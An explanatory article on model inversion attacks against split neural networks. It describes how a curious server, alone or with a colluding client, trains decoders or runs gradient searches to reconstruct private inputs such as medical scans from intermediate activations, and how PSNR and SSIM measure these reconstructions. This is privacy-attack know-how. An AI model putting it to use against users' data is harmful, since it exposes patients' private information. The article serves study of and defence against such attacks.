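# Black-box model inversion by a curious server and a colluding client

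## The parties, the split network and the measures of reconstruction

A hospital may want to use a neural network to look for tumours in its scans, but the network is too large for the computer beside the scanner. The hospital's device runs only the first few layers and sends their output to a cloud server, which runs the remaining layers and returns a finding. The scan itself never leaves the hospital. Model inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the scan from this output. Researchers have tried it on networks ranging from small image classifiers to language models.

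The client holds the private input and runs the first layers of the network, and the server runs the rest. The client's part is called the client model, f1, and the server's part is called the server model, f2. For an input x, the client computes the intermediate output v = f1(x) and sends it to the server, which computes the prediction f2(v). Many papers call v "smashed data", "features" or "activations". The split point is the last layer that the client runs.

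*Extracting Private Data from a Neural Network*, a tutorial from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The client model scrambles each image, without encrypting it, by turning its 784 pixels into 500 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the pixels with negative results set to zero. The server model turns those 500 numbers into ten probabilities, one for each digit.

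### Why the network is in two parts

One reason to split a network is computing load. In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) point out that phones and sensors lack the processing power, storage and battery to run a large network alone, while uploading all the raw data to a server uses a lot of bandwidth. In the journal extension, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, they list what an engineer weighs in choosing the split point: total delay, the device's energy use and the client model's memory use. They cite measurements from an earlier system, Neurosurgeon, which divided the image classifier AlexNet between a mobile device and a cloud server over WiFi. At the best split point, the divided network was faster and used less energy than either machine working alone, partly because the client's output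 v was smaller than the original image.

Those constraints do not include privacy, and in practice they favour an early split. The device usually keeps a few convolutional layers, and the heavier layers go to the server. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, so their output still has roughly the layout of a picture.

The other reason is that raw data stay with the client, which matters a great deal in medicine. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, proposed the arrangement for health institutions that want to train a network together but cannot share patient records. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) compared it on five health datasets with federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and shares its updates. Split learning produced models that were about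 as useful and required less work from the client. The same paper credits split learning with a lower risk of inversion than federated learning, but this does not establish that v is safe to hand over. Work by He and colleagues had already challenged the general belief that a server learns little about an input if it receives only intermediate values.

The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes split inference from split learning by whether the network is still in training. In split inference, training has finished and the weights are fixed. The client sends v and receives only a prediction.

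In split learning the two parties are still adjusting the weights, and information flows in both directions. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes one round. The client sends v. The server finishes the computation, measures the error L against the correct answer, and calculates the gradient ∂L/∂v, which gives, for each number in v, how much a small change in it would change the error. The server sends this gradient back, and the client uses it to update f1. In a U-shaped variant the client also runs the last few layers, so the prediction also stays with the client.

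During training, a dishonest server can forge the gradients it returns and so steer the client model, over many rounds, towards outputs that are easy to invert. Zhou and colleagues call such a server active, and one that only analyses the messages it receives passive. Forging gradients does not work in split inference, because f1 no longer changes once training is over.

### Two meanings of model inversion

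In a split network, model inversion means recovering the particular input that produced an observed output, such as a patient's scan from the v that the device just sent. Much of the literature uses the same term for recovering a model's training data or a typical member of one of its classes. OpenMined's tutorial describes the difference as one between live data and historic training data. The two uses sometimes overlap. Zhou and colleagues define model inversion as recovering training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents, but they also include attacks on split inference, where the target may be an input that no model has ever trained on.

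The best-known attack on training data is in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015). The attacker has the victim's name and access to a face-recognition model that returns a confidence score for every name it covers, but has no output that came from a photograph of the victim. Starting from a blank image, the attacker repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence in the victim's name, and stops when the confidence no longer improves. The models in the experiment covered 40 people, with seven training photographs of each.

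To test their reconstructions, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and had to pick out the same person or answer that the person was absent. With reconstructions from the simplest of three models, the more skilled workers were right close to 95% of the time, compared with just under 20% for random guessing. The model had not trained on the victim's photograph shown to the workers, so the test measured whether the reconstruction looked like the person rather than whether it matched any one photograph.

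Recovering a single scan is a different task, and He and colleagues give two reasons to expect it to be harder. A model's weights contain traces of its training data but none of an input that arrives after training. Training data also tend to follow a common pattern that an attacker can exploit, and a new input may not follow it. However, the attacker of a split network has v, which depends directly on the input and which Fredrikson's attacker lacked. Experiments must determine how far v makes up for the missing traces.

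### Attackers and their access

The attacker is usually the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and returns the right predictions, so the client has no misbehaviour to detect, but the server also tries to learn more from v than the prediction requires.

In collusion, two parties pool what they hold. When several clients use one server, the client that helps the server is the accomplice, and the client whose inputs they reconstruct is the victim. The accomplice can contribute its copy of the client model, and the server can contribute its record of what the victim sent. The threat model in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) permits this collusion. It has one honest-but-curious server, any number of clients, and at least one party trying to steal the others' inputs.

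What an attack can do then depends on access to the client model:

- A white-box attacker knows and uses the architecture and weights of f1, and can therefore calculate how any change to a guessed input would change v. This is less far-fetched than it may sound, since, as He and colleagues observe, many model owners download a published network and deploy it as it is.
- A black-box attacker does not use the weights, but can submit inputs to f1 and see the outputs. Each submission yields one matched pair of input and output.
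- A query-free attacker has neither the weights nor the ability to submit inputs. In their journal version, He and colleagues still allow this attacker some auxiliary data, meaning inputs of the same general kind as the victim's, such as faces where the network recognises faces.

Other papers define these terms differently, which makes their results easy to misread. Fredrikson and colleagues call access to a commercial prediction service black-box if a customer can query the whole model but not download it. The customer sees final predictions but never v. For Zhou and colleagues, a black-box attacker does not know the architecture or the weights. Titcombe and colleagues call their attack black-box because it does not use the client model's weights. Their wording also covers an attacker who has the weights but ignores them, which matters when a client with its own copy of f1 joins the attack.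 The same paper uses "white box" only for attacks that extract memorised training data, so its remarks on white-box defence concern attacks with a different target from the white-box attack of He and colleagues.

### Measuring a reconstruction

The simplest score for a reconstructed image is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract each reconstructed pixel from the original, square the difference, and average over all pixels. Papers more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

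PSNR = 10 · log10(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. For pixels between 0 and 1, MAX is 1, so a PSNR of 20 dB means an MSE of 0.01, and 40 dB means 0.0001. A typical pixel is therefore off by a tenth of the full brightness range at 20 dB and by a hundredth at 40 dB. A higher PSNR means the attacker has reconstructed the image more accurately.

In their journal version, He and colleagues count a reconstruction as good above 10 dB because they could recognise the image by eye at that level. At 10 dB the MSE is 0.1, a large error that puts a typical pixel off by nearly a third of the range. They were discussing results on MNIST, whose white strokes on a black background stay legible under heavy damage. There is little reason to expect the same threshold to hold for a face or a scan.

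PSNR weights every pixel equally, whatever it depicts, so a reconstruction that reveals less can score higher. Suppose an attacker recovers a portrait perfectly except that every pixel is too bright by 0.2. The MSE is 0.04 and the PSNR about 14 dB, though anyone who knows the sitter would recognise the picture. Now suppose the attacker recovers a plain background exactly but blurs the face beyond recognition. If the face fills a tenth of the frame and the typical error on its pixels is 0.2, the MSE falls to 0.004 and the PSNR rises to about 24 dB.

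The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a partial remedy. It compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = (2ab + c)(2s + d) / ((a² + b² + c)(p² + q² + d))

In this formula, a and b are the average brightness of the two patches, p and q are their standard deviations, s is the covariance between them, and c and d are small constants that prevent division by zero. An image's score is the average over its patches, and identical images score 1. He and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1, while *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) gives the range as −1 to 1. The formula allows the wider range because the covariance is negative when one patch tends to be bright where the other is dark. Blurring reduces contrast and lowers SSIM, so the blurred face above would lose much of its advantage, at least in the patches that contain it.

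*LOKI* (2023), a paper on attacks against federated learning, gives an example in which PSNR and SSIM rank two originals in opposite order. The attack had reconstructed an image from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the task was to find which original in the batch it came from. The original with the highest PSNR, 16.45 dB, was the wrong one and had an SSIM of only 0.17. The correct original had a PSNR of 12.04 dB and an SSIM of 0.88.

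SSIM can also disagree with human judgement. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) show two reconstructions of one image, of which people could recognise only the one that scored worse on MSE, PSNR and SSIM. They also attacked 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, asked five people to identify the content of each reconstruction, and used the answers to rank the classifiers by how much they leaked. They compared this ranking with the ranking by each score, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.56 for the best existing score, which compares sets of images rather than pairs. A defence that lowers SSIM may therefore leave people just as able to recognise the picture.

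Sun and colleagues reconstructed images from training gradients. Reconstructions from v may go wrong in other ways, and the exact correlations may not carry over. In their preliminary trial, using a second classifier to label the reconstructions came closer to human judgement, with a correlation of 0.70 for a classifier with 82% accuracy but only 0.50 for one with 65%. This method works only where the private fact is a category the classifier can recognise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found no consensus in the broader field on how to define or score attacks that recover training data.

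Text needs different measures because a language model processes it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a recovered token is either right or wrong. Token recovery is the share of the victim's tokens that the attacker recovers. Zhou and colleagues list several related measures, including the rate of mismatched tokens; BLEU, which counts short word sequences that two texts share; and ROUGE, which measures how much of the original text reappears.

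All of these measures count words, but some words reveal more than others. If an attacker reconstructs "Mrs Keller tested positive for hepatitis" with "diabetes" as the last word, five of the six words are right but the diagnosis is wrong. The reconstruction "Keller has hepatitis" contains only two of the original words but reveals the patient's name and diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise pairing overlap scores with measures of meaning and of specific content, such as the share of names the attacker recovers.

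## One split network attacked with and without its weights

In 2019, He, Zhang and Lee attacked one small classifier at three levels of access: with the client model's weights, with only the ability to submit inputs to it, and with neither. Zhou and colleagues call this the first systematic study of model inversion against split inference. Researchers have since improved on all three attacks, so the scores show what a server could do at the time. They are still useful for comparing the levels of access, because He and colleagues used the same network and type of image for each.

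The classifier was LeNet-5, a network for recognising handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In a fully connected layer, every output number depends on every input number. He and colleagues split the network after the first convolutional layer and, in separate tests, after the second, where the client also applied the activation step that sets negative values to zero. All the fully connected layers ran on the server. In the journal version, He and colleagues give these scores for reconstructed MNIST digits:

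| Attack | Split after the first convolutional layer | Split after the second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: search using the weights | 39.69 dB, SSIM 1.00 | 15.10 dB, SSIM 0.60 |
| Black-box: decoder trained on queries | 40.72 dB, SSIM 0.99 | 20.81 dB, SSIM 0.80 |
| Query-free: search through a stand-in | 17.86 dB, SSIM 0.64 | 8.03 dB, SSIM 0.38 |

The conference paper also covers CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which He and colleagues classified with a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The photographs help check explanations that fit the digits.

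### Searching with the weights

A white-box attacker can run f1 on any guess and compare the result with the output v that the victim sent. The attack starts from an arbitrary image x and keeps adjusting it to make this quantity smaller:

‖f1(x) − v‖² + λ · TV(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the guess's output and the victim's. The second is a penalty on total variation, which adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels:

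TV(x) = Σ √((x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])² + (x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])²)

A flat area adds nothing to this sum, a clean edge adds something along its length, and speckle adds something at almost every pixel. The penalty therefore favours images made of smooth patches, and λ sets how much it counts. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) had already combined a distance term with a total-variation penalty, but to study what image classifiers retain about a picture rather than to mount an attack.

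The attacker calculates the gradient of the quantity with respect to x to find which way to change each pixel. For the distance term, the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f1(x) − v), where J holds the derivative of every output number with respect to every pixel. The attacker needs the weights of f1 to calculate J. Ordinary training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the image. He and colleagues started from a uniform grey image and took 500 steps for early split points and 5,000 smaller steps for deep ones.

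To illustrate the descent, let the client model be f1(a, b) = (2a + b, a + b), and suppose the victim sent (7, 4). With no smoothness penalty, the guess (0, 0) gives a squared distance of 7² + 4² = 65. The gradient is −36 for a and −22 for b, so the attacker raises both. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient moves the guess to (3.6, 2.2), whose output of (9.4, 5.8) has a squared distance of 9. Two steps later, the guess is about (2.8, 1.6), with an output of about (7.2, 4.4).

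The true input is (3, 1). By this point the output nearly matches, but b is still wrong by more than 0.6. Correcting it takes dozens more steps of this size, because raising a slightly and lowering b slightly more has little effect on the output. An attacker who stops when the outputs look close can therefore end up with a noticeably wrong input.

When the client ran only the first convolutional layer, the search reconstructed the digits with a PSNR of 39.69 dB, which means that a typical pixel was off by about 1% of the brightness range. After the second layer, the typical error rose to about 18%, though He and colleagues could still recognise the digits.

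### Learning the inverse from queries

Without the weights an attacker cannot calculate J, so the search has no direction to follow. He and colleagues trained a second network, the decoder, to map outputs straight back to inputs. The attacker first submits images x₁ to xₘ to the client model and records the output for each, which yields m matched pairs (f1(xᵢ), xᵢ). The server already receives v for everything the client model processes, so it needs only someone who can feed chosen images into f1, such as a colluding client. The attacker then adjusts the decoder g to minimise its average squared error on these pairs:

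(1/m) · Σ ‖g(f1(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

Finally, the attacker applies the decoder g to the victim's output. The decoder does not have to resemble the client model, and He and colleagues gave theirs an entirely different architecture.

The server trains the decoder once, before the attack, and then reconstructs each victim's image in a single pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, report that a pass takes roughly 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with the 6 seconds per image that Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported for gradient descent. For a server that handles thousands of requests, this difference in speed may matter as much as image quality.

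In the two-number example, queries can replace the weights completely. The attacker submits (1, 0) and receives (2, 1), then submits (0, 1) and receives (1, 1). An attacker who knows that f1 only forms weighted sums can write the output for any input (a, b) as a · (2, 1) + b · (1, 1). Setting this equal to the victim's (7, 4) gives 2a + b = 7 and a + b = 4, so a = 3 and b = 1. The general inverse is a = v₁ − v₂ and b = 2v₂ − v₁, and a decoder trained on enough examples would approach the same formula.

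Two queries suffice because this client model is linear and its two outputs determine its two inputs. Neither query has to look like the victim's input. If the model had activations between its layers, a few queries would not be enough to recover the whole mapping, and the attacker would have to collect many examples and fit a decoder to them.

The black-box scores in the table come from an attacker who used digit images that were not in the classifier's training set. When He and colleagues gave the attacker the training images instead, the scores were slightly lower, at 39.64 dB after the first layer and 20.35 dB after the second. Keeping the training set secret therefore offers no protection if an attacker can collect similar images elsewhere.

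### Building a stand-in without queries

The query-free attacker has v, the server model f2 and some labelled images of the right kind. He et al. used these to train a stand-in client model, g, by connecting it to the real server model. The attacker passes a labelled digit through g, passes the result through f2, and measures the error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.99 gives about 0.01. The attacker changes only the weights of g until the combined network classifies well, then runs the white-box search on g for an image x whose output g(x) is close to the victim's v.

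The attack assumes that a stand-in that lets the server classify correctly will also produce outputs like those of f1, but this may not hold. Suppose that the server model in the two-number example uses only the second number it receives and outputs whether that number exceeds 3. The stand-in g(a, b) = (a + 2b, a + b) then leads to the right classification for every input, because its second number always equals that of f1. Its first number can be wrong without affecting the classification. Inverting the victim's output (7, 4) through this stand-in means solving a + 2b = 7 and a + b = 4, which gives (1, 3) instead of the true input, (3, 1).

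A real server model uses more of v than this, so it constrains the stand-in more. Even so, the query-free scores are much worse than the others. The PSNR is 17.86 dB after the first layer and 8.03 dB after the second, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 13% and 40%. The second-layer PSNR falls short of He and colleagues' 10 dB threshold for a good reconstruction, though the SSIM passes their alternative threshold of 0.3.

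The SSIM figures for this attack are also uncertain. The conference paper reports the same two PSNRs, but with SSIMs of 0.70 and 0.32, for an attacker who has neither the original training images nor the client model's architecture. The journal paper's SSIMs of 0.64 and 0.38 match another row of the conference results, for an attacker who has the original images but not the architecture. With either set of figures, the query-free attack has the lowest scores of the three attacks at both split points.

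Knowing the architecture helped. A stand-in with the right architecture, trained on different images, let the attack reach 21.53 dB and an SSIM of 0.91 after the first layer. An attacker who also had the original training images reached only 17.60 dB, despite knowing more. He and colleagues report a single score for each setting and no spread over repeated runs, so one trained stand-in may just have turned out better than another. Gaps of three or four decibels within this group of tests are probably not worth interpreting.

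On CIFAR-10, the query-free attack succeeded only when the network was split after the first layer and the attacker had either the architecture or the original images. With neither, the attack scored 13.06 dB at that split, with an SSIM of 0.16. The conference abstract claims that a server can accurately recover an arbitrary input without queries or access to the client's data or computations. The results for digits at the early split point partly support this claim, but those for photographs do not. Later attacks add constraints to make the stand-in's outputs resemble the ones the victim sends.

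### Why the decoder did better than the search

The attacker without the weights, who used a decoder, did better than the attacker with them, who used a search. After the first convolutional layer, the decoder was ahead by only about one decibel, and both reconstructions were close to perfect. After the second layer, the decoder was ahead by 5.7 dB, so its squared error was little more than a quarter of the search's.

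The main reason is that the decoder, unlike the search, had trained on thousands of digits. By the second layer, the client model has discarded some of the image, so many different images produce nearly the same output. The search can return any of them, even one that looks nothing like a digit. The decoder fills in the missing detail with strokes like those in its training images.

He and colleagues also trained a decoder on random noise, for an attacker who can submit inputs but doesn't know what the victim's images look like. After the second layer its score fell to 7.72 dB and an SSIM of 0.43, far below the white-box search, so being able to query the network did not make up for not knowing what digits look like.

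To remove the effect of the weights, He and colleagues also had a black-box attacker train an imitation of f1 on matched pairs, then run the white-box search through the imitation. After the second layer, this attack scored 15.41 dB, almost the same as the 15.10 dB of the search through the true client model. A decoder in the same comparison scored 20.35 dB. More accurate weights would therefore not have closed the gap between the search and the decoder.

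The journal version states that He and colleagues set λ, the weight of the smoothness penalty, to zero for every split point before the first fully connected layer, which includes both split points in the table. The conference paper recommends a small λ for early splits and a larger one for deep splits. Both papers report identical scores. If the journal's setting applies to these scores, only the match with v and the grey starting image guided the search.

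PSNR also favours the decoder, because the attacker trained it to minimise squared error, from which PSNR is calculated. This cannot explain the whole difference, because SSIM after the second layer also rose, from 0.60 to 0.80.

An attacker who has the weights can still generate as many matched pairs as they like on their own computer and train the same decoder, as He and colleagues point out. A white-box attacker can therefore always do at least as well as a black-box attacker with the same images. The experiment instead compares a method that learns from examples with one that does not.

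Later white-box attacks used better knowledge of what images look like. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes one that replaced the total-variation penalty with a pre-trained autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, to keep the search among natural-looking images. Reconstructions improved significantly, so the 15.10 dB score, which came from one early method, is not the best an attacker with the weights can achieve. Decoders are still popular. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) attributes this to the direct correspondence between each input and its output, which gives the attacker plenty of training pairs, and cites experiments in which decoders produced better reconstructions.

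The results on photographs support this explanation at some split points and not at others. After the fourth convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the search scored 19.47 dB and a decoder trained on other photographs scored 19.36 dB, so the decoder no longer had an advantage. A plausible reason is that handwritten digits are all much alike, whereas photographs of varied objects give a decoder less to rely on when details are missing.

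After the first layer of the same network, the decoder again did far better than the search, reaching 49.02 dB against 37.59 dB. Knowledge of photographs cannot be the reason, because a decoder trained on pure noise reached 48.59 dB. This layer computes 64 weighted sums at each position in the image, where the original has three colour values, and the client sent them before any activation step. Very likely, v still determined the image almost completely, as in the two-number example, and the decoder only had to undo a linear calculation, which it can learn from any varied set of inputs. The search had the same information but may have stopped before it finished correcting errors in the directions in which the output barely changes.

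This account does not explain why the noise-trained decoder did so much worse on MNIST after the first layer, which is also a convolution without an activation step. The decoder reached only 14.76 dB there, and He and colleagues do not give a reason.

### What a decoder does with missing information

Suppose a client model sends only one number, f1(a, b) = a + b, and the victim's output is 4. The attacker has trained a decoder on data in which three equally common inputs add up to 4: (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The decoder has to return the same answer for all three. Returning (1, 3) would give squared errors of 0, 2 and 8, an average of 3.33. Returning (2, 2) would give errors of 2, 0 and 2, an average of 1.33, which is the lowest possible. Training by squared error therefore leads the decoder to return (2, 2), whichever of the three inputs the victim had.

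The same holds for any client model. Take all the inputs that share a given output v, and let m be their average, weighted by how common each input is. For any answer g the decoder might give,

average of ‖x − g‖² = average of ‖x − m‖² + ‖m − g‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when g equals m. The best decoder under squared error therefore returns the average of all the inputs that could have produced v, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image. More training does not reduce the first term. It measures how much the possible inputs differ from one another, so it limits the average PSNR that any attack can reach from v alone.

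The weights in this average come from the attacker's data. If (3, 1) made up half of the inputs that add up to 4, and the other two a quarter each, the decoder would return (2.25, 1.75). The victim's output is 4 in both cases. The decoder fills in what the client model discarded with whatever was typical of the decoder's training set, and the attacker cannot tell from the reconstruction which parts came from the victim.

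Dosovitskiy and Brox computed summaries of edge directions from greyscale versions of photographs, then trained a decoder to reconstruct the original colour photographs from these summaries, which contained no colour information. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because each usually has the same colour. It left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. A reconstruction can therefore contain details that the client never sent, and the wrong ones can look as convincing as the right ones.

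Averaging also explains why these reconstructions look blurred. If the attacker's data contained only (1, 3) and (3, 1), the decoder would still return (2, 2), an input that never occurs. In an image, an edge that might lie in several places becomes a soft gradient covering all of them. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* treats blur as a measure of how much the client model ignores. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) likewise says that such decoders produce over-smoothed results because they average all potential reconstructions.

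A search instead resolves the same uncertainty according to where it begins. When the output is a + b = 4, every pair that adds up to 4 is a perfect match. A search that changes a and b equally arrives at (2, 2) from (0, 0), but at (2.5, 1.5) from (1, 0). A smoothness penalty on neighbouring values would favour (2, 2) even if every victim's true values were (3, 1).

With real networks, this can leave a searched image sharper but less accurate. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the 1,000 numbers near the end of a classifier to produce five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph, all practically the same to the classifier. When Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the two methods on AlexNet, the searched images looked sharper than the decoder's. For the higher layers, however, the search completely lost the colours and positions of objects, while the decoder kept both in blurred form. The decoder's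 total error was much lower, even for early layers where the searched images still looked better. A blurred picture with the features in the right place may be more useful for identifying a face than a sharp one that misplaces them.

### The effect of a deeper split

Every score in the table drops when the client also runs the second convolutional layer. The CIFAR-10 results extend this decline to deeper layers. The search scored 37.59 dB after the first convolutional layer, 19.47 dB after the fourth and 13.38 dB after the sixth. By the sixth layer, the SSIM had fallen to 0.16 and He and colleagues found the images hardly recognisable. A decoder trained on different photographs did little better at that layer, scoring 13.95 dB with an SSIM of 0.22.

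Deeper layers are harder to invert because each step can merge inputs that earlier steps kept apart. An activation step turns both −1 and −5 into zero, and a pooling step reduces a small patch to one summary value. As more inputs share an output, the decoder averages over a wider range of images, so the reconstruction becomes more blurred.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, express this with conditional entropy, H(x | v), the average uncertainty in bits that remains about the input once the attacker has seen the output. When the output (7, 4) determines the input (3, 1), no uncertainty remains. When the output is 4 and three equally common inputs could have produced it, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between input and output is the other side of the same calculation:

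I(x; v) = H(x) − H(x | v)

It measures how much of the original uncertainty about the input the output removes. Liu and colleagues combine these two quantities with the entropy of v and the average number of non-zero values in v to estimate how hard an attack will be. Entropy alone does not predict what a particular attacker will recover, because an attacker may have all the necessary information and still use it badly, as appears to have happened with the search after the first CIFAR-10 layer.

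He and colleagues tested every possible split point in LeNet-5 with the query-free attack. The quality of the recovered digits fell gradually through the convolutional layers, then dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer. They say this is because a fully connected layer mixes values from all over the picture, which destroys the layout that convolutional layers keep, and because it usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. They therefore recommend that the client run at least one fully connected layer before sending anything.

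Mixing inputs does not by itself remove information. The client model f1(a, b) = (2a + b, a + b) is a fully connected layer, since both outputs depend on both inputs, yet an attacker can invert it with two queries. The model that sends only a + b also mixes its inputs, but it protects them by sending one number instead of two. A fully connected layer that outputs as many independent numbers as it receives would scramble the picture but hide little from an attacker who can train a decoder.

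The test also used the weakest of the three attacks, which had already fallen to about 8 dB after the second convolutional layer, so its failure at the next stage may be due more to the stand-in than to v. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a stronger test by training a separate decoder on matched pairs for each layer of AlexNet. Their error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, consistent with the drop He and colleagues saw. But the colours and approximate positions of objects survived through all three fully connected layers. Even from the last of these, which outputs 1,000 class scores, the decoder produced a blurred image that resembled the original.

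They also tested whether AlexNet's layers were too small to carry the details. They trained the decoder together with the AlexNet layers below it, which stayed the same size but could adapt to reconstruction. The decoder could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, so the layer was large enough. AlexNet had lost the details because its training rewarded only correct classification. The protection from a deep split therefore depends on what the client's layers have been trained to discard. A hospital's client model trained to find small tumours, for example, might have to preserve fine detail that a network for telling cats from lorries can discard. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that how much a deeper split protects depends on the architecture and the task, so depth alone is not a reliable guarantee.

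Running a fully connected layer on the client also takes a lot of computation. These layers come last in most image classifiers, so the client would first have to run every convolutional layer, and a device that can do that has less need for a server. He and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may be too much for a small device. In the journal version, they also test noise and dropout, which don't require moving the split point.

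## A server and a client working together

The black-box attack of He and colleagues requires feeding chosen images into the client model. The server cannot do this alone because, as Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi explain in *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), it has no copy of the client model and no way to query it in the standard split learning protocol. But when several clients use one server, they usually hold copies of the same client model, so a single cooperative client can give the server this access. Titcombe and colleagues worked out how such a pair would attack another client.

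There may be many possible accomplices. A hospital may have too few scans to train a good network alone, so several hospitals train one together and each keeps a copy of f1. Organisations that did not help train the network may later use it, and they need copies too. The number of possible accomplices therefore grows with the number of users, and a victim may not know who most of them are.

In this threat model, a third party organises the training, and the server and the colluding client don't have to break the protocol. They only share what the protocol has already given them, so the victim sees nothing unusual.

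### The attack step by step

Suppose Hospital A is helping the server against Hospital B. Hospital A gives the server its copy of f1 and a collection of its own scans. They run every scan through f1 and store each output with the scan that produced it. They then train a decoder on these pairs, as He and colleagues did with their queries. The server runs the decoder on the outputs that Hospital B has sent to reconstruct an approximation of each scan.

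The decoder works on Hospital B's outputs because both hospitals use the same weights, so a given scan would produce the same v at either hospital. If the weights differed, the decoder would receive outputs unlike those it was trained on.

The two-number client model from earlier, f1(a, b) = (2a + b, a + b), shows why neither party can recover the victim's input alone. The server has the victim's output, (7, 4), but does not know the rule that produced it. The accomplice knows how to reverse the rule but needs that output to do so. Together they can compute a = 7 − 4 = 3 and b = 4 − 3 = 1, which gives the victim's input, (3, 1).

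Titcombe and colleagues also describe two arrangements in which one party attacks without help:

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What the attacker must still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Server with a colluding client | The client model and a dataset, both from the accomplice; the outputs that every client sends | Nothing further |
| Server alone | The outputs that every client sends | A copy of the client model, by fraud, coercion or theft; a dataset of its own |
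| Client alone | The client model and its own data | The victim's outputs, by intercepting what the victim sends to the server |

Encrypting the connection between client and server would stop most interception, and so would largely deal with the client who acts alone. It would not protect v from the server, which has to read v to compute a prediction. OpenMined's tutorial likewise notes that encryption could deter an outsider but would not help against a malicious server.

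The difficulty for a server acting alone is getting the client model. It could pose as a client to receive a copy, or steal one, which may take little effort if the model is part of a phone app that anyone can install. With language models, the server may not need to do either, because clients often start from a pre-trained model that the server also has. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning (further training on the client's own text) changes the weights so little that the server can use its original copy to predict the client's labels accurately and infer the input from them.

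### The experiment on handwritten digits

Titcombe and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier on 40,000 images from MNIST. They trained the decoder on 5,000 other MNIST images, which stood in for the accomplice's data, and checked it on 5,000 more. A real accomplice would probably have contributed its data to the classifier's training, but He and colleagues' results suggest that this makes little difference to a decoder.

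To find out how much data the attack needs, the researchers repeated it with smaller sets. With 250 images, or about 25 of each digit, the reconstructions showed which digit the victim's image contained, except in the examples of 4 and 8. They did not reproduce the details of the handwriting. With 1,250 images, many of those details appeared.

The reconstructions were generic mainly because 250 examples were too few for the decoder to learn how to extract the handwriting details in the outputs. A decoder with more training images recovered details from the outputs of an undefended classifier of the same kind, so the main reason cannot be that the client model discarded them, as it did in the earlier example where three inputs shared one output. A server and client that start with poor reconstructions can therefore gather more data and try again on the same outputs.

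The harm from a generic reconstruction depends on the task and on who sees it. Titcombe and colleagues point out that in cancer detection the class alone can expose a patient, whereas in a task such as locating the eyes and mouth in a photograph, an attacker would need the details of the particular face. However, a server that runs the final layers computes the prediction, so it already knows the predicted class and would learn little new from the reconstructions from 250 images. The accomplice would learn more, as would a server in the U-shaped variant, where the client computes the prediction.

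In the next test, Titcombe and colleagues trained the decoder on 5,000 images from EMNIST, a dataset that includes handwritten letters, and then used it to reconstruct MNIST digits. The results were blurrier and noisier than those from the decoder trained on digits, but they still showed the class of each image and some of its individual details. The researchers conclude that an attacker needs only vague knowledge of the victim's data, such as that the images are greyscale, simple and drawn by hand.

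This result matters most for a server acting alone, which has to assemble its own dataset. A colluding server would have the accomplice's data, which should be much closer to the victim's. In this test, the attacker needed to know less about the data, since the letters were the wrong kind of image. But it still needed a copy of f1, the true client model, to obtain matched pairs from them.

OpenMined's tutorial reports the same outcome with a different client model. A decoder with only two layers, trained on letters, produced recognisable digits even though the client ran a fully connected layer, a protection He and colleagues had recommended.

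Letters and digits both consist of pen strokes on a plain background, though, so the EMNIST result does not show that any dataset will work. According to the tutorial, a decoder trained on photographs of dogs could not reconstruct medical images from a network that identifies tumours, because it would have learned to invert only a narrow part of what the client model can output. The poor scores that He and colleagues got on MNIST with a decoder trained on noise support this claim.

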